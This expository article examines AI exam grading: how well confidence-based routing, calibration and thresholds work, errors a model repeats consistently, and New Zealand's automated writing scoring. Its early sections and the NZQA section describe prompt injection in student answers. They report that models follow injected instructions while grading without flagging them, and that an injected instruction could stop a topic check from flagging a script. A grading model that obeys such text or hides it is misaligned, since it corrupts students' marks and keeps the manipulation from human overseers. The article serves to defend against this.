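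A model may recognise manipulative text without mentioning it. In *BrowseSafe++*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave models web pages containing injected instructions, once with an ordinary task and once with the question of whether the page contained an attack. In 74% of the cases where a model followed the instruction during the task, the same model flagged the page when asked. Asking a model separately whether an exam answer contains such instructions can therefore reveal manipulation that it does not report while grading.

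Wanjura and colleagues recommend that another model review the transcripts in high-stakes grading. The reviewing model needs to see the student's original text, because the grader's comments will usually show no sign of manipulation.

### A notebook grader that checks for hidden characters

Some checks don't need a model. *Beyond Unit Tests* (Hajizada, Ansari and Di Caro, 2026) describes a system that graded four assessments in a machine learning course of 24 students at Carnegie Mellon University in Qatar. The students submitted notebooks, which are files that combine code, results, charts and written explanation. Before a notebook reaches the model, the software searches it for invisible characters that could hide an instruction from a human reader. If it finds any, it removes them and flags the submission for the instructor to review. It also marks off the student's text from the grading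 instructions and keeps every score within the permitted range.

The instructor reviews every score before release, flagged or not, so the model's coverage is zero. The flag only shows where to look more closely. Reviewing every score is manageable with 24 students, but a national exam would have to use the flag to select which scripts a human reads at all.

The researchers tested the system on 21 notebooks, consisting of three weak originals and six manipulated versions of each. With gpt-4.1 as the grader, none of the manipulated versions gained marks. With the smaller gpt-4.1-mini, all six versions of one answer gained marks, by an average of one point out of ten, while versions of another lost an average of 0.83 points out of eight. Only one of the six kinds of manipulation used hidden characters, so the check for those characters would not flag the other five. An inflated score within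 the permitted range also looks like any other score.

The check takes almost no effort to run, but it can flag honest work. Persian and Arabic text can contain invisible characters that control how letters join or which way a line runs, and a student can unknowingly copy other invisible characters from a web page. Hajizada and colleagues estimate that marking one assignment by hand takes about ten hours, but they have not measured how long the instructor's review takes.

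### What a flag means for the student

Detecting visible instructions requires a detector that judges meaning. Chen and colleagues tested several on a text version of their web pages. The first two columns of the table below show the share of clean pages each detector flagged and the share of attacks it caught, the latter calculated from its published accuracy. The last two columns apply those rates to a hypothetical exam with 990 honest candidates and ten who cheat.

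| Detector | Clean pages flagged | Attacks caught | Honest candidates flagged | Cheats flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 21% | 97% | 210 | 10 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 15% | 97% | 149 | 10 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4% | 77% | 37 | 8 |
| BrowseSafe-Guard | 7% | 94% | 73 | 9 |

The researchers trained BrowseSafe-Guard, a small detector, on pages from the same collection, so its results probably overstate its accuracy. Exam answers may also cause fewer false alarms than web pages, which are full of buttons and help text that tell the reader to do things. Even so, with the most cautious detector in the table, more than four out of five flagged candidates would be honest.

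Reading a model's internal activity can also provide a signal when a grader reports nothing, but this has the same weakness. In *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection*, Kale and Vishwanath (2026) studied probes, simple classifiers used to detect signs of an attack in that activity. Standard probes flagged 92% to 98% of harmless texts formatted like attacks. Adding such texts to the training data as harmless examples cut this to 3% to 16% in familiar applications.

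An exam office can find out its false-alarm rate more easily than its miss rate. When Liu compared detectors on two collections of text from AI agents' tools, those with many false alarms on one collection tended to have many on the other, but their ranking by attacks caught was much less consistent between the two.

With error rates like these, a flag can justify having a human read the script, but it cannot be evidence of misconduct. The evidence would be an instruction in the text itself, which an investigator can look for in the original file with any hidden characters made visible. If there is no instruction, the accusation should be dropped. If there is one, the student may still have an innocent explanation, such as quoting an attack in an answer about computer security.

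A case of AI use by students rather than graders shows why students need a chance to explain. Fisher (2026), in *University professor catches 31 out of 35 students using AI on midterm*, describes a professor who hid a prompt in an exam to expose students using AI. Two students contested their grades. One succeeded after explaining that her screen's dark mode had made the text visible and she had taken it for part of the instructions.

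Missed attempts create a different unfairness. If the grader ignored the injected instructions, the student gets the mark the work deserved, while another student who was caught faces an inquiry for the same attempt. If the grader followed them, the inflated score becomes final. To estimate how often the detector misses an attempt, a board needs people to read a random sample of the unflagged scripts. If they read 300 and find no injected instructions, up to about 1% of the unflagged scripts could still contain them, or about 1,000 in an exam with 100,000 unflagged scripts.

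## CHiL(L)Grader: keeping confident scores and sending the rest to teachers

Most wrong scores come from the model misjudging an honest answer, not from cheating. CHiL(L)Grader, which Raikote and colleagues at Stockholm University presented in March 2026, tries to catch these errors by keeping only the scores the model is confident in and sending the other answers to a teacher, whose corrections help to retrain the model. On two of three datasets, the kept scores agreed well with human marks, but the system kept a smaller share of the scores than the abstract suggests.

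### From an answer to a routing decision

The grader is Qwen-2.5-7B, a small open model that the researchers trained further on answers with human marks. For each answer, the software takes every mark the question allows and calculates how likely the model would be to output it. There is no random sampling, so a second run gives the same score. A two-mark question produces three numbers, z₀, z₁ and z₂, which are the logarithms of those likelihoods. The softmax formula turns them into probabilities that add up to 1:

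P(g) = exp(z_g / T) / Σ_h exp(z_h / T)

The sum runs over all possible marks h. The most probable mark becomes the score, and its probability is the confidence. The temperature T controls how strongly the formula favours the most probable mark. Suppose z₀, z₁ and z₂ are −5, −3 and −1.

| Temperature | P(0 marks) | P(1 mark) | P(2 marks) |
|---|---|---|---|
| T = 0.5 | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.98 |
| T = 1 | 0.02 | 0.12 | 0.87 |
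| T = 2 | 0.09 | 0.24 | 0.67 |

The score is two marks at every temperature, and only the confidence changes. With a threshold of 0.8, the software would keep this score at T = 1 and send the answer to a teacher at T = 2.

Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, introduced temperature scaling as a way to calibrate a model. Choosing T requires a measure of how badly calibrated the model is. Expected calibration error (ECE) sorts the answers into groups with similar confidence and averages the gaps:

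ECE = Σ_b (n_b / n) × |accuracy_b − average confidence_b|

Here n_b is the number of answers in group b and n is the total. Suppose a grader has an average confidence of 0.95 on 60 answers and gets 48 of them (80%) right. On another 40 answers its average confidence is 0.65, and it gets 28 (70%) right. The gaps are 0.15 and 0.05, so the ECE is 0.6 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.11. CHiL(L)Grader tries values of T from 0.1 to 2.0 on answers with known marks and uses the one that gives the lowest ECE. Raikote and colleagues treat an ECE below 0.1 as acceptable.

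For confidence to be useful for routing, it must also be higher for right scores than for wrong ones, which a low ECE does not guarantee. If a grader is right 70% of the time and has a confidence of 0.7 on every answer, its ECE is zero, but no threshold can separate its right scores from its wrong ones. Temperature scaling does little to fix this because it raises or lowers all the confidences together. When a question has only two possible marks, it never changes which of two answers has the higher confidence.

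After the teacher has marked the low-confidence answers, the system retrains the model on those corrections, mixed with older examples from similar questions. When the researchers left out the older examples in a trial with another model, QWK fell from 0.863 to 0.025. The system then recalculates T using the answers whose scores it kept. That works in an experiment, where every answer already has a human mark, but in live use nobody would have marked the kept answers. A school would need people to mark some of them to keep the confidence figures accurate.

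### Setting the threshold by the cost of a mistake

Suppose a wrong score costs L, a human marking costs H, and the model's confidence is c. Keeping the score has an expected cost of (1 − c) × L, because 1 − c is the chance that it is wrong. Sending the answer to a human costs H. It is therefore worth keeping the model's score only when:

(1 − c) × L < H, or equivalently c > 1 − H/L

This is a version of Chow's rule, which the survey *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) dates to 1970. In the form given in *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023), a wrong prediction has a penalty of 1, and a system declines to predict when its highest probability is no more than 1 minus the penalty for declining. If that penalty is 0.2, as in an example from *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020), the threshold is 0.8.

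The table applies the rule when a human marking costs £1, using invented costs for a wrong score. The third column gives the expected cost of keeping a score with a confidence of 0.93.

| Use of the score | Cost of a wrong score | Expected cost at 0.93 | Threshold | Decision at 0.93 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Practice quiz | £2 | £0.14 | 0.50 | Keep |
| End-of-term test | £10 | £0.70 | 0.90 | Keep |
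| School-leaving exam | £100 | £7.00 | 0.99 | Send to a human |

Few schools could quantify the harm of a wrong score, but the rule can also be used in reverse to work out how much harm a chosen threshold implies. A threshold of 0.8 implies that a wrong score is as bad as the work of marking five answers by hand. CHiL(L)Grader's threshold in data mining was only 0.4, which implies that a wrong score is less bad than the work of marking two.

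A single confidence threshold also does not account for the greater harm a wrong mark does to a candidate near a grade boundary. Among deployed systems, Texas sends about a quarter of answers to human scorers, with low confidence as one of the reasons, and New Zealand has humans mark the scripts near the pass line.

The rule assumes that the human is always right. Lonkar (2026), in *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition*, gives a version for fallible reviewers. If the human is wrong with probability r, sending the answer has an expected cost of H + r × L, and the threshold falls to 1 − r − H/L. With r = 0.1, the thresholds in the table become 0.40, 0.80 and 0.89. The exam answer with a confidence of 0.93 now stays with the model, since the expected cost is £7 with the model's score and £11 with a human's. A larger L still raises the threshold, but never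 above 0.9, because the human is right only 90% of the time.

Human graders can differ a lot. In *Where LLM Graders Succeed and Break*, Habibullah, Alshoibi and colleagues (2026) had two people independently grade each of 570 students' work in a computer vision exam. The two totals differed by an average of 2.61 marks out of 35, ranging from 0.85 to 3.55 depending on the pair of graders. Gemini 3 Flash came within 1.64 marks of the two graders' average. That comparison favours the model, because averaging two people's marks cancels some of their errors, but the model also did better than a single human grader in a test designed to correct for this.

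These figures are averages over whole exams, but a confidence threshold sends humans the hardest answers, on which they, like the model, are probably less reliable than usual. If an answer is ambiguous, a clearer rubric or a second marker may help more than having one person grade it.

### Results on three datasets

The researchers tested CHiL(L)Grader on answers from a university data mining course (questions worth 5, 8 or 10 marks), elementary school science answers (marked from 0 to 4) and engineering answers (marked from 0 to 2). No teacher took part, so when the system sent an answer to a human, the researchers used the mark already in the dataset. The tests therefore show how the routing performs when the human's mark is treated as correct, but not how long teachers would take or how often they would disagree.

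| Dataset and round | Threshold | Coverage | QWK of kept scores | QWK of the model's scores on answers sent to humans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data mining, after one round | 0.4 | 35.1% | 0.88 | 0.54 |
| Science, after one round | – | 36.1% | 0.76 | 0.25 |
| Science, after two rounds | – | 43.2% | 0.41 | 0.33 |
| Science, after three rounds | – | 47.5% | 0.72 | 0.50 |
| Engineering, after three rounds | 0.5 | 90.3% | 0.67 | 0.09 |
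| Engineering, after three rounds | 0.8 | 44.6% | 0.84 | 0.42 |

In data mining, the model's more confident scores were more accurate. The system kept its scores for 46 of the 131 test answers and sent the other 85 to humans. The model's mean absolute error was 0.70 marks on the answers it kept and 2.17 on those it sent on. It had scored 69 of those 85 answers incorrectly, so most of the human marking was needed.

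The kept scores were still less accurate than a QWK of 0.88 suggests. It can be worked out from the appendix that only 21 of the 46 matched the human mark exactly, while 20 were one mark out and five were further out. The QWK is high partly because most of the errors were small, and probably also because pooling questions worth 5, 8 and 10 marks spreads the marks out. A score within one mark may be good enough for feedback on a ten-mark question, but in an exam with a pass mark, one-mark errors on more than 40% of the kept answers could change many results.

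The threshold partly explains this. With up to 11 possible marks, the model can spread its probability over two or three neighbouring marks, so even a reasonable score may have a confidence of only 0.4 or 0.5. Raising the threshold to 0.5 gave a QWK of 0.92 but cut coverage to 17.6%. The researchers compared thresholds on the same 131 answers they used for the main result, so the chosen threshold probably looks a little better than it would on a new exam.

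The tradeoff of a higher threshold is clearer in Engineering, where raising it from 0.5 to 0.8 increased the QWK of the kept scores from 0.67 to 0.84 but halved coverage. For every 1,000 answers, a teacher would have to mark about 554 instead of 97.

In science, the system failed in the second round. The kept scores reached a QWK of only 0.41, compared with 0.33 for the answers sent to humans, so confidence barely separated the two groups. Raikote and colleagues attribute this to a temporary change in the test material, and the QWK for kept scores recovered to 0.72 in the next round. They could detect the failure because they had human marks for every answer. A school using the system would have released the kept scores without knowing they were unreliable.

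According to the abstract, CHiL(L)Grader scores 35% to 65% of answers at "expert-level quality", defined as a QWK of at least 0.80. The main results support the lower figure but not the upper one. The QWK of the kept scores passed 0.80 in data mining, at 35.1% coverage, and in engineering, at 44.6%, but never in science. The 65% appears elsewhere in the article as the top of the coverage range the researchers aimed for when choosing a threshold. No result listed in the main text or appendix combines a QWK of at least 0.80 with coverage near 65%.

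It is also unclear how much the retraining helped. On data mining questions already in the training set, the share of exactly right scores fell from 41.6% to 30.3% after a round of corrections, while QWK barely changed. On new questions, QWK rose from 0.37 to 0.47. It is unclear from the article's labels whether the before and after figures cover the same answers. Much of the main improvement reported for data mining may come from keeping fewer scores.

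Temperature scaling reduced calibration error from 0.270 to 0.094 in data mining and from 0.097 to 0.046 in engineering, with little change in science. The best temperature was 1.82 in engineering, which lowers confidence, and 0.34 in data mining, which raises it. The model had therefore been underconfident in data mining, although the article describes such models as severely overconfident. Because the best temperature differs between courses, a school would need to fit it separately for each one.

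### Asking the model, sampling it, or reading its probabilities

CHiL(L)Grader takes its confidence from the probabilities the model assigns to each mark. Other common methods are asking the model to state its confidence, or running it several times and counting how often it gives the same score. Two studies from 2026 compared all three methods and reached different conclusions about which was best.

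*When Can We Trust LLM Graders?* (Vasquez Ferrer, Turgut and colleagues, 2026) tested seven open models on chemistry, elementary science and electronics answers. The models had to decide whether each answer met a rubric item. *Confidence Estimation in Automatic Short Answer Grading with LLMs* (Cong, Hahn and colleagues, 2026) tested one model, gpt-oss-20b, which had to judge elementary science answers correct or incorrect.

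| Calibration error (ECE, lower is better) | Vasquez Ferrer and colleagues | Cong and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Seven, 4 to 120 billion parameters | gpt-oss-20b |
| Correction applied first | None | Fitted on 10% of the answers |
| Stated confidence | 0.166 | 0.051 |
| Repeated sampling | 0.229 | 0.029 |
| Token probability | 0.235 | 0.096 |

The main difference is probably that Cong and colleagues corrected the confidence figures, while Vasquez Ferrer and colleagues used raw ones, which are very high with repeated sampling. In the latter's tests, all five runs agreed on 89.5% of the sampled verdicts, which counts as a confidence of 1.0. The average confidence was about 0.97, but only about 74% of the verdicts were right, and this gap accounts for practically all of the method's ECE. Cong and colleagues first adjusted every method's figures using answers with human marks, which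 can remove a uniform excess of confidence. They also varied the randomness between runs, which may have produced more disagreement.

A school with no marked answers would therefore do better to ask the model to state its confidence, which also needs only one run. Among the models in the first study, this worked best with GPT-OSS-120B, whose ECE averaged 0.100. With a few hundred marked answers, repeated sampling becomes competitive, although it takes several times as much computing. It is also less well calibrated for some answers than its average suggests. In the second study, the gap between confidence and accuracy was 0.279 for its worst group of answers, slightly larger than the 0.259 for stated confidence.

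CHiL(L)Grader belongs to the token-probability family of methods, which had the highest calibration error in both studies. Cong and colleagues explain that the probability of the final word mostly reflects how strongly the model favours a verdict it has already reached, not how likely that verdict is to be right. Their procedure may have added to the problem, because they calculated the probabilities without the model's written reasoning. The probabilities may therefore describe a different judgement from the one the model reached after reasoning. CHiL(L)Grader, by contrast, takes its score and confidence from the same calculation.

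Confidence scores can be tested on ranking as well as calibration, by checking how often right verdicts get higher confidence than wrong ones. For the larger models in the first study, token probability ranked verdicts slightly better than stated confidence in chemistry and elementary science, which could help a school that fits its own threshold. None of the methods ranked verdicts very well. The best result across all models and datasets was 73%, where guessing would give 50%.

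That limits how much work teachers can save by relying on confidence. If a school accepted errors in at most 5% of the verdicts it kept, it could keep only 19.5% of all verdicts from the best model in the first study. Cong and colleagues got better results by combining all three methods with a measure of how consistently humans had marked similar answers. Sending the least certain 40% to humans raised accuracy on the remainder from about 70% to about 90%. The combined measure needs existing human marks on similar answers, which a school won't have for a question it has just written.

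### Why confidence fails on new questions

Hendrickx and colleagues distinguish two reasons for a model to decline to answer. A student's answer may be ambiguous, like Ines's half-sentence, or it may be unlike anything in the training data. Confidence is better for detecting ambiguity. On unfamiliar material, a model still distributes its probability over the possible marks, and the softmax formula allows it to put 95% on the wrong one.

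Calibration has the same limitation. Guo and colleagues assume that the answers used to fit the temperature come from the same population as those the model will later score. Suppose a school sets its confidence threshold at 0.90 because a wrong score costs £10 and human marking costs £1 per answer. On last year's questions, scores with a confidence of 0.93 were right 93% of the time, but on a new question they are right only 70% of the time. The school still keeps these scores under its routing rule, at an expected cost of £3 each instead of the £1 for human marking.

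CHiL(L)Grader was much less accurate on questions outside its training set. Before any corrections, its QWK in data mining was 0.71 on familiar questions and 0.37 on new ones. Its confidence partly reflected this difference. The appendix figures imply that it sent humans 34 of the 42 answers to new questions and 51 of the 89 answers to familiar ones. But all the science test questions were new, and in the second round on those questions its confidence hardly helped.

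A model's accuracy on one exam is also a poor guide to its accuracy on the next. Habibullah and colleagues tested 17 open models on a second exam, in machine learning, and found no correlation between the models' errors on the two exams. Small changes to the instructions mattered too. Adding three sentences that told the grader to be harsh made 14 of the 17 models unusable on the computer vision exam by the researchers' standard. A single sentence forbidding partial credit for code that didn't run made two of three models give zero to nearly everyone.

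They did not measure confidence, but score changes this large would make any earlier calibration unreliable. An exam office should therefore have humans mark a sample of answers to every new question before applying a threshold, and repeat the check whenever it changes the rubric, prompt or model. Hendrickx and colleagues also describe separate filters that compare new examples with the training data and withhold unfamiliar ones. With such a filter, unfamiliar answers would go to a human regardless of the model's confidence.

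### Errors that the model repeats

A model can give an answer the same wrong score every time. Suppose the rubric for the flooding question awards a mark for "impermeable surfaces", and a candidate writes that rain can't soak into concrete. A model that accepts only the technical term will withhold the mark on every run, with high confidence, from every candidate who words the answer that way.

Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, studied such errors in trivia and science questions. They counted an error as self-consistent if the model's main answer and 15 further samples all had the same wrong meaning. Larger models made far fewer errors that varied between samples, but about as many or slightly more self-consistent errors. A detector based on disagreement between samples had an 82% to 92% chance of ranking a varying error as less certain than a right answer. For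 self-consistent errors, the chance was 36% to 54%, about as good as guessing or worse. Detectors based on the model's probabilities, its own assessment of its answer or its internal activity also did worse on self-consistent errors, but the drop was smaller.

In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, Ding (2026) found the same problem with difficult multiple-choice science questions. GPT-4.1 gave the same answer in at least 80% of samples on 77% of the questions, and that answer was wrong on 48% of those. The smaller GPT-4.1-mini, when told to reason step by step, was wrong on 28% of the questions where it was equally consistent. These percentages don't carry over to exams, because newer models make fewer errors on such questions and grading an answer is a different task from producing one. But agreement between runs still measures only how stable a judgement is, and a model grading exams can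 repeat the same misunderstanding in every run.

CHiL(L)Grader's retraining can't be relied on to correct these errors. Teachers mark only the answers on which the model has low confidence, so its confident errors don't reach them or enter the training data. If the corrections also make the model more confident overall, as intended, even fewer of its remaining errors will reach a teacher.

A second model can find some of these self-consistent errors. Tan and colleagues found that Llama 3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made self-consistent errors. A school could therefore send an answer to a human whenever two different models disagree about its score, however confident each is. But models from different companies do not make errors fully independently. Ding found that smaller GPT and Claude models chose the same wrong answers more often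 than chance would explain.

Blind marking of a random sample of the kept answers is the more dependable check. If 5% of the kept scores are wrong, a sample of 60 has about a 95% chance of including at least one wrong score. When an error comes from a misreading of the rubric, correcting that one answer is not enough. *LLM-based Automated Grading with Human-in-the-Loop* (Li, Chu and colleagues, 2025) describes a system in which the model generates questions about the rubric for an expert and uses the replies to add explanations to it. In the flooding example, adding one line that accepts "rain can't soak into concrete" could correct the mark of every candidate who wrote it, provided the model then rescores their answers.

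## New Zealand: humans mark the scripts near the pass line

New Zealand's national writing test has only two results, pass and fail, and humans mainly read the scripts with totals near the pass line. CHiL(L)Grader instead sends an answer to a teacher when the model has low confidence in the mark, whether or not that mark could change the student's result. *Embracing AI in student assessments* (Klinkum, 2025) reports that over 55,000 students took the New Zealand test in May 2025, the first time automated scores counted. Klinkum heads the New Zealand Qualifications Authority (NZQA), the government agency that runs the test.

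### A test that students have to pass

Each student writes two pieces, one of about 150 words and one of 250 to 300. The rubric has four elements (accuracy, content, language and structure), each marked from 0 to 4, so each piece is marked out of 16 and the two together, here called a script, out of 32. NZQA's *Marking for Literacy, Numeracy, Te Reo Matatini me te Pāngarau* explains that the only grades are Achieved and Not Achieved. NZQA sets the pass line, or cut score, separately for each version of the test and does not fix the pass rate in advance.

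Students need to pass writing, reading and numeracy tests to receive any certificate in NCEA, the country's main school qualification. Until the end of 2027, they can earn 20 credits in other ways instead, according to RNZ's *More students passing maths and reading, fewer in writing* (2025). The Otago Daily Times' *New school report revealed* (2026) reports that about 10,000 students in Year 12 and 5,000 in Year 13, the last two years of school, had not met the requirement by the end of 2025. These figures cover all three subjects, so writing accounts for only some of these students.

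Most students first take the writing test in Year 10, and NZQA offers it twice a year, so a wrong fail usually means an unnecessary resit. But a student who wrongly fails just before leaving school could leave without a certificate. A student who wrongly passes may miss out on extra teaching.

NZQA introduced automated scoring to return results sooner and give schools more time to help students before the next test. NZQA's *AI marking for Literacy Writing assessments* says automated scoring and other changes brought results forward by 3.5 to 4.5 weeks in 2025.

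Before that, NZQA had tried automated scoring on about 36,000 students' work from September 2024. Klinkum told RNZ (2025) that the agreement rate was 80%, the same as for human marking. According to a letter from NZQA (2025), the human figures it used for comparison were 87% agreement when markers checked end-of-year exams and 75% when they checked schools' own assessments. Neither figure comes from the writing test, so they don't show how often two of its markers would agree. The 80% refers to whether a student had achieved the standard, so the model and the human reached different results for about 7,000 students.

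### The 2025 model and its replacement

An outside company supplied the model that scored the 2025 tests. In its letter, NZQA describes this model as different from a large language model such as ChatGPT and says the company trained it on human marks from three earlier rounds of the test. NZQA was also building its own model, which in 2025 only helped to check the marking, according to *NZCER review of NZQA's internal Automated Text Scoring (ATS) Model Performance* (Dong, Darr and Lawes, 2026). NZQA commissioned that review from the New Zealand Council for Educational Research, where Dong, Darr and Lawes work. The in-house model first scored a live test in May 2026, according to the *AI Literacy Marking Tool Technical Review Report* (2026) by the technology consultancy ClearPoint.

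The in-house model is based on DeBERTa-v3-Large, a language model from 2021 that is small by current standards. NZQA trained it to read a piece of writing and predict the human marker's four marks to two decimal places. It does not write text or follow instructions. NZQA has two versions, one for each length of piece, and plans to retrain them before each round.

The in-house model appears to be more accurate than the commercial model it replaced. According to NZQA, the commercial model's marks on individual rubric elements matched the human's exactly 64.9% of the time in May 2025. Dong and colleagues found a rate of 79.7% for the in-house model on scripts from the same round, but they had merged marks of 0 and 1, which makes agreement slightly easier.

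Injected instructions would have little effect on a model like this, since it would score an order to award full marks as part of the student's writing. But NZQA also uses Claude Sonnet 4.6, which does follow instructions, to check whether each piece is on topic and whether it contains signs of harmful intent. Dong and Darr (2026), in *NZQA Automated Text Scoring (ATS) review*, warn that a student could use an injected instruction to stop this check from flagging the script for a human. They also found it unclear whether the check would catch a student who copied out the question or the rubric, since the copied text is on topic.

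ClearPoint's *AI Literacy Marking Tool Assessment* (2026) reports that in an earlier test on 1,000 samples, every piece the topic check flagged was off topic. That result does not show how many off-topic pieces the check missed.

### Which scripts a human reads

In May 2025, human markers re-marked work within 1.5 score points of the pass line. They also marked any work the model had flagged for low confidence, for instance because it was too short or repetitive. If only one of a student's two pieces "met the criteria", the markers received both. NZQA seems to mean the criteria for human marking, not the criteria for passing.

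NZQA employed 43 experienced markers for this work. They marked the responses of 20,128 students, over 36% of those who took the test. With two pieces per student, that is about 40,000 pieces of writing.

For May 2026, Dong and Darr describe three groups of scripts:

| Group | Approximate number | Reason for human marking |
|---|---|---|
| Near the expected pass line | 10,000 | A small error could change the result |
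| Flagged for low confidence or safety | 5,500 | The score may be unreliable, or the content worrying |
| Very low or very high scores | Up to 1,000 | The model has seen few examples of such marks |

Together these groups made up about 30% of all scripts, so about 70% kept the model's score. The number of human check markers for the national literacy and numeracy tests fell from 100 in 2024 to 34 in 2026, according to a paper for the secondary teachers' union reported in the Otago Daily Times' *'AI should assist teachers, not replace them'*.

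The human markers don't see the model's scores, so their marks are also a fair test of the model. The human mark replaces the model's wherever the two differ.

NZQA has to choose the scripts for human marking before the results are final, so it uses the expected pass line. If the final line were one point higher, a margin of 1.5 points on each side of the expected line would cover 2.5 points below the final line and only half a point above it. NZQA could send a few more scripts to markers once it has set the final line.

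NZQA has not published how many results the human markers changed, but a human would probably have given a different result to some of the scripts that only the model read. In the trial, the model and a human reached different results for 20% of students. The same rate in May 2025 would mean about 11,000 students. To catch them all, the markers would have had to reverse 55% of the 20,128 results they checked. Unless the model was consistently too harsh or too generous, markers should reverse only about half the results even for scripts right on the pass line.

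Klinkum told a parliamentary committee that automated scoring combined with 40% check-marking gave an agreement rate "far higher than human-to-human", School News reported. This comparison favors the system because, when the human's mark replaces the model's, the final result agrees with that human by definition. In a fairer test, a second human would mark the same scripts blind.

### How closely the model matched human markers

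Dong and Darr compared the in-house model with human markers on 32,406 pieces of writing from May 2026. They measured typical error using the root mean squared error (the square root of the average squared error), which gives large errors more weight than the MAE does.

| | Each rubric element (0–4) | Total for a piece (0–16) |
|---|---|---|
| Exact agreement | 79.6% | 40.1% |
| Agreement within one point | 99.8% | 84.5% |
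| QWK | 0.763 | 0.872 |
| Typical error | 0.455 | 1.20 |
| Model's average minus human's | −0.07 | −0.29 |

The model was nearly always within one mark on an element, but its errors on a piece tended to go in the same direction, so they added up in the total. The typical error on the total was 1.20. It would have been about 0.9 if the errors on the four elements had been independent.

The model was weakest at marking accuracy, which covers grammar, punctuation and spelling. For the longer piece in the first week of testing, humans gave 2,693 pieces a 3 for accuracy, and the model's rounded mark for 1,509 of them was a 2. The model also barely distinguished between the other three elements. Its marks for content, language and structure had correlations of 0.90 to 0.93 with one another, compared with 0.61 to 0.63 for the human marks. A total can still be about right when this happens, but the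 separate marks are a poor guide to what a student should work on. Students can't see the reasons for the model's marks either. According to ClearPoint, NZQA dropped a component that would have explained individual scores because it decided it didn't need explanations at that level.

Agreement was similar across the groups of students that Dong and Darr compared:

| Group | Pieces | Exact agreement on elements | QWK |
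|---|---|---|---|
| Female | 6,512 | 80.1% | 0.759 |
| Male | 10,713 | 80.1% | 0.771 |
| Gender unknown | 15,138 | 79.0% | 0.750 |
| Māori | 9,223 | 80.7% | 0.757 |
| Non-Māori | 23,140 | 79.1% | 0.763 |
| Pacific | 5,690 | 79.6% | 0.764 |
| Non-Pacific | 26,673 | 79.6% | 0.761 |

The review also gives agreement rates of 70% to 74% for students grouped by the Equity Index, a measure of the socio-economic barriers they face. These rates are lower than the others, probably because they come from the September 2025 test, when agreement was lower for everyone. The number of pieces in each of the three groups exactly matches the September 2025 data.

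A separate comparison of average scores does use the May 2026 counts. For each task, the model's scores put Māori students, Pacific students and students facing more barriers slightly further behind their peers than the human markers' scores did. The largest extra gap, between students facing the most and the fewest barriers in the second week, was 0.055 points, or about 0.4 marks out of 32 if that figure is an average per element. Dong and Darr reasonably conclude that the model added no large new disparity. But the differences all run in the same direction, so NZQA should check whether they persist in later rounds.

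### How far from the line an error still matters

An 84.5% chance of being within one point sounds reassuring, but whether a one-point error matters depends on where the pass line is. Suppose that the model's total for a piece is d points from the line. Suppose also that the human's total differs from the model's by a normally distributed error with a typical size of 1.2 points. The chance that the human's total is on the other side of the line is then:

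P(wrong side) = Φ(−d / 1.2)

Φ(x) is the share of a normal distribution that lies below the point x standard deviations above its mean. For a piece one point from the line, d / 1.2 is 0.83, and the chance is about 20%.

| Distance from the line | Chance of being on the wrong side | Human readings per changed result |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 points | 34% | 3 |
| 1 point | 20% | 5 |
| 2 points | 5% | 21 |
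| 3 points | 0.6% | 160 |

Human marking is therefore well worth the effort close to the line, but hardly worth it three points away. If a wrong result is as bad as the work of marking 20 scripts, then under the rule from the previous section, humans should read every script with more than a 5% chance of a wrong result. On these figures, those are the scripts within about two points of the line.

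The calculation treats each piece separately, as if it had its own pass line, but a student passes or fails on the overall score. The typical error on a whole script is about 1.7 points (1.2 × √2) if the errors on the two pieces are independent, and 2.4 points if they are always the same size and in the same direction.

| Distance of the script's total from the line | Independent errors | Errors in the same direction |
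|---|---|---|
| 0.5 points | 38% | 42% |
| 1 point | 28% | 34% |
| 2 points | 12% | 20% |
| 3 points | 4% | 11% |

To keep the chance of a wrong result below 5%, the margin would have to be 2.8 points if the errors on a script's two pieces were independent and 3.9 if they always went in the same direction. NZQA did not say in its letter whether the 1.5-point margin of 2025 applied to one piece or to the whole script. With the 2026 model's errors, a script just outside a 1.5-point margin on the 32-mark total would have about a 19% chance of being on the wrong side of the pass line, even if the errors were independent.

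These figures also give a rough estimate of how many results human marking changed in May 2026. If the 10,000 scripts near the line were spread evenly within three points of it, and the errors on the two pieces were independent, the markers would have reversed about 2,200 results. If they were all within 1.5 points, the number would be about 3,300. NZQA has both sets of scores, so it could count the changed results exactly.

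The model scored pieces an average of 0.29 points lower than the human did, so near the pass line its fails are more likely to be wrong than its passes. Allowing for this difference, a piece the model scores one point below the line has about a 27% chance of deserving to pass, while a piece one point above has about a 13% chance of deserving to fail. Extending the margin for human marking further below the line than above it would catch more wrong results for the same amount of marking. NZQA could also correct the model's scores for the average difference first.

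The calculation also treats the human's score as correct, although some of the changed results only replace one defensible judgement with another. Averaging two blind human marks would reduce this problem but double the cost of marking the boundary group.

### Boundary routing and confidence routing

A rule that sent a script to a human unless the model's total was very likely to be exactly right would send most scripts, because the model's total matched the human's exactly only 40.1% of the time. Many of those scripts would be five or six points from the pass line, where an error of one or two points wouldn't change the result, so the boundary rule doesn't send them to humans.

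The boundary rule applies the same typical error to every piece, although some pieces are harder to score than others. Suppose the model could estimate its error for each piece separately. A piece three points from the line with a typical error of three points would have a 16% chance of being on the wrong side. A piece one point from the line with a typical error of half a point would have a 2% chance. A two-point margin would send only the second piece to a human, even though the first is more likely to be on the wrong side.

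NZQA could combine the two rules by dividing the distance from the pass line by the typical error for that piece of writing, but it does not. Its low-confidence flag sends a script to a human whatever the total, and is largely a check for off-topic or otherwise unscorable writing. A combined rule would need calibrated error estimates for individual pieces, which NZQA would have to test against human marks across the full range of scores.

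The flag is still needed because the normal distribution underestimates rare, large errors. In the May 2025 data, Dong and colleagues found six essays on which the model and the human differed by more than two points on an element. The differences arose because part of the text was lost before it reached the model, not because the model misjudged the essays. Similar losses could make an essay that should clearly pass score too far below the line for the boundary rule to apply.

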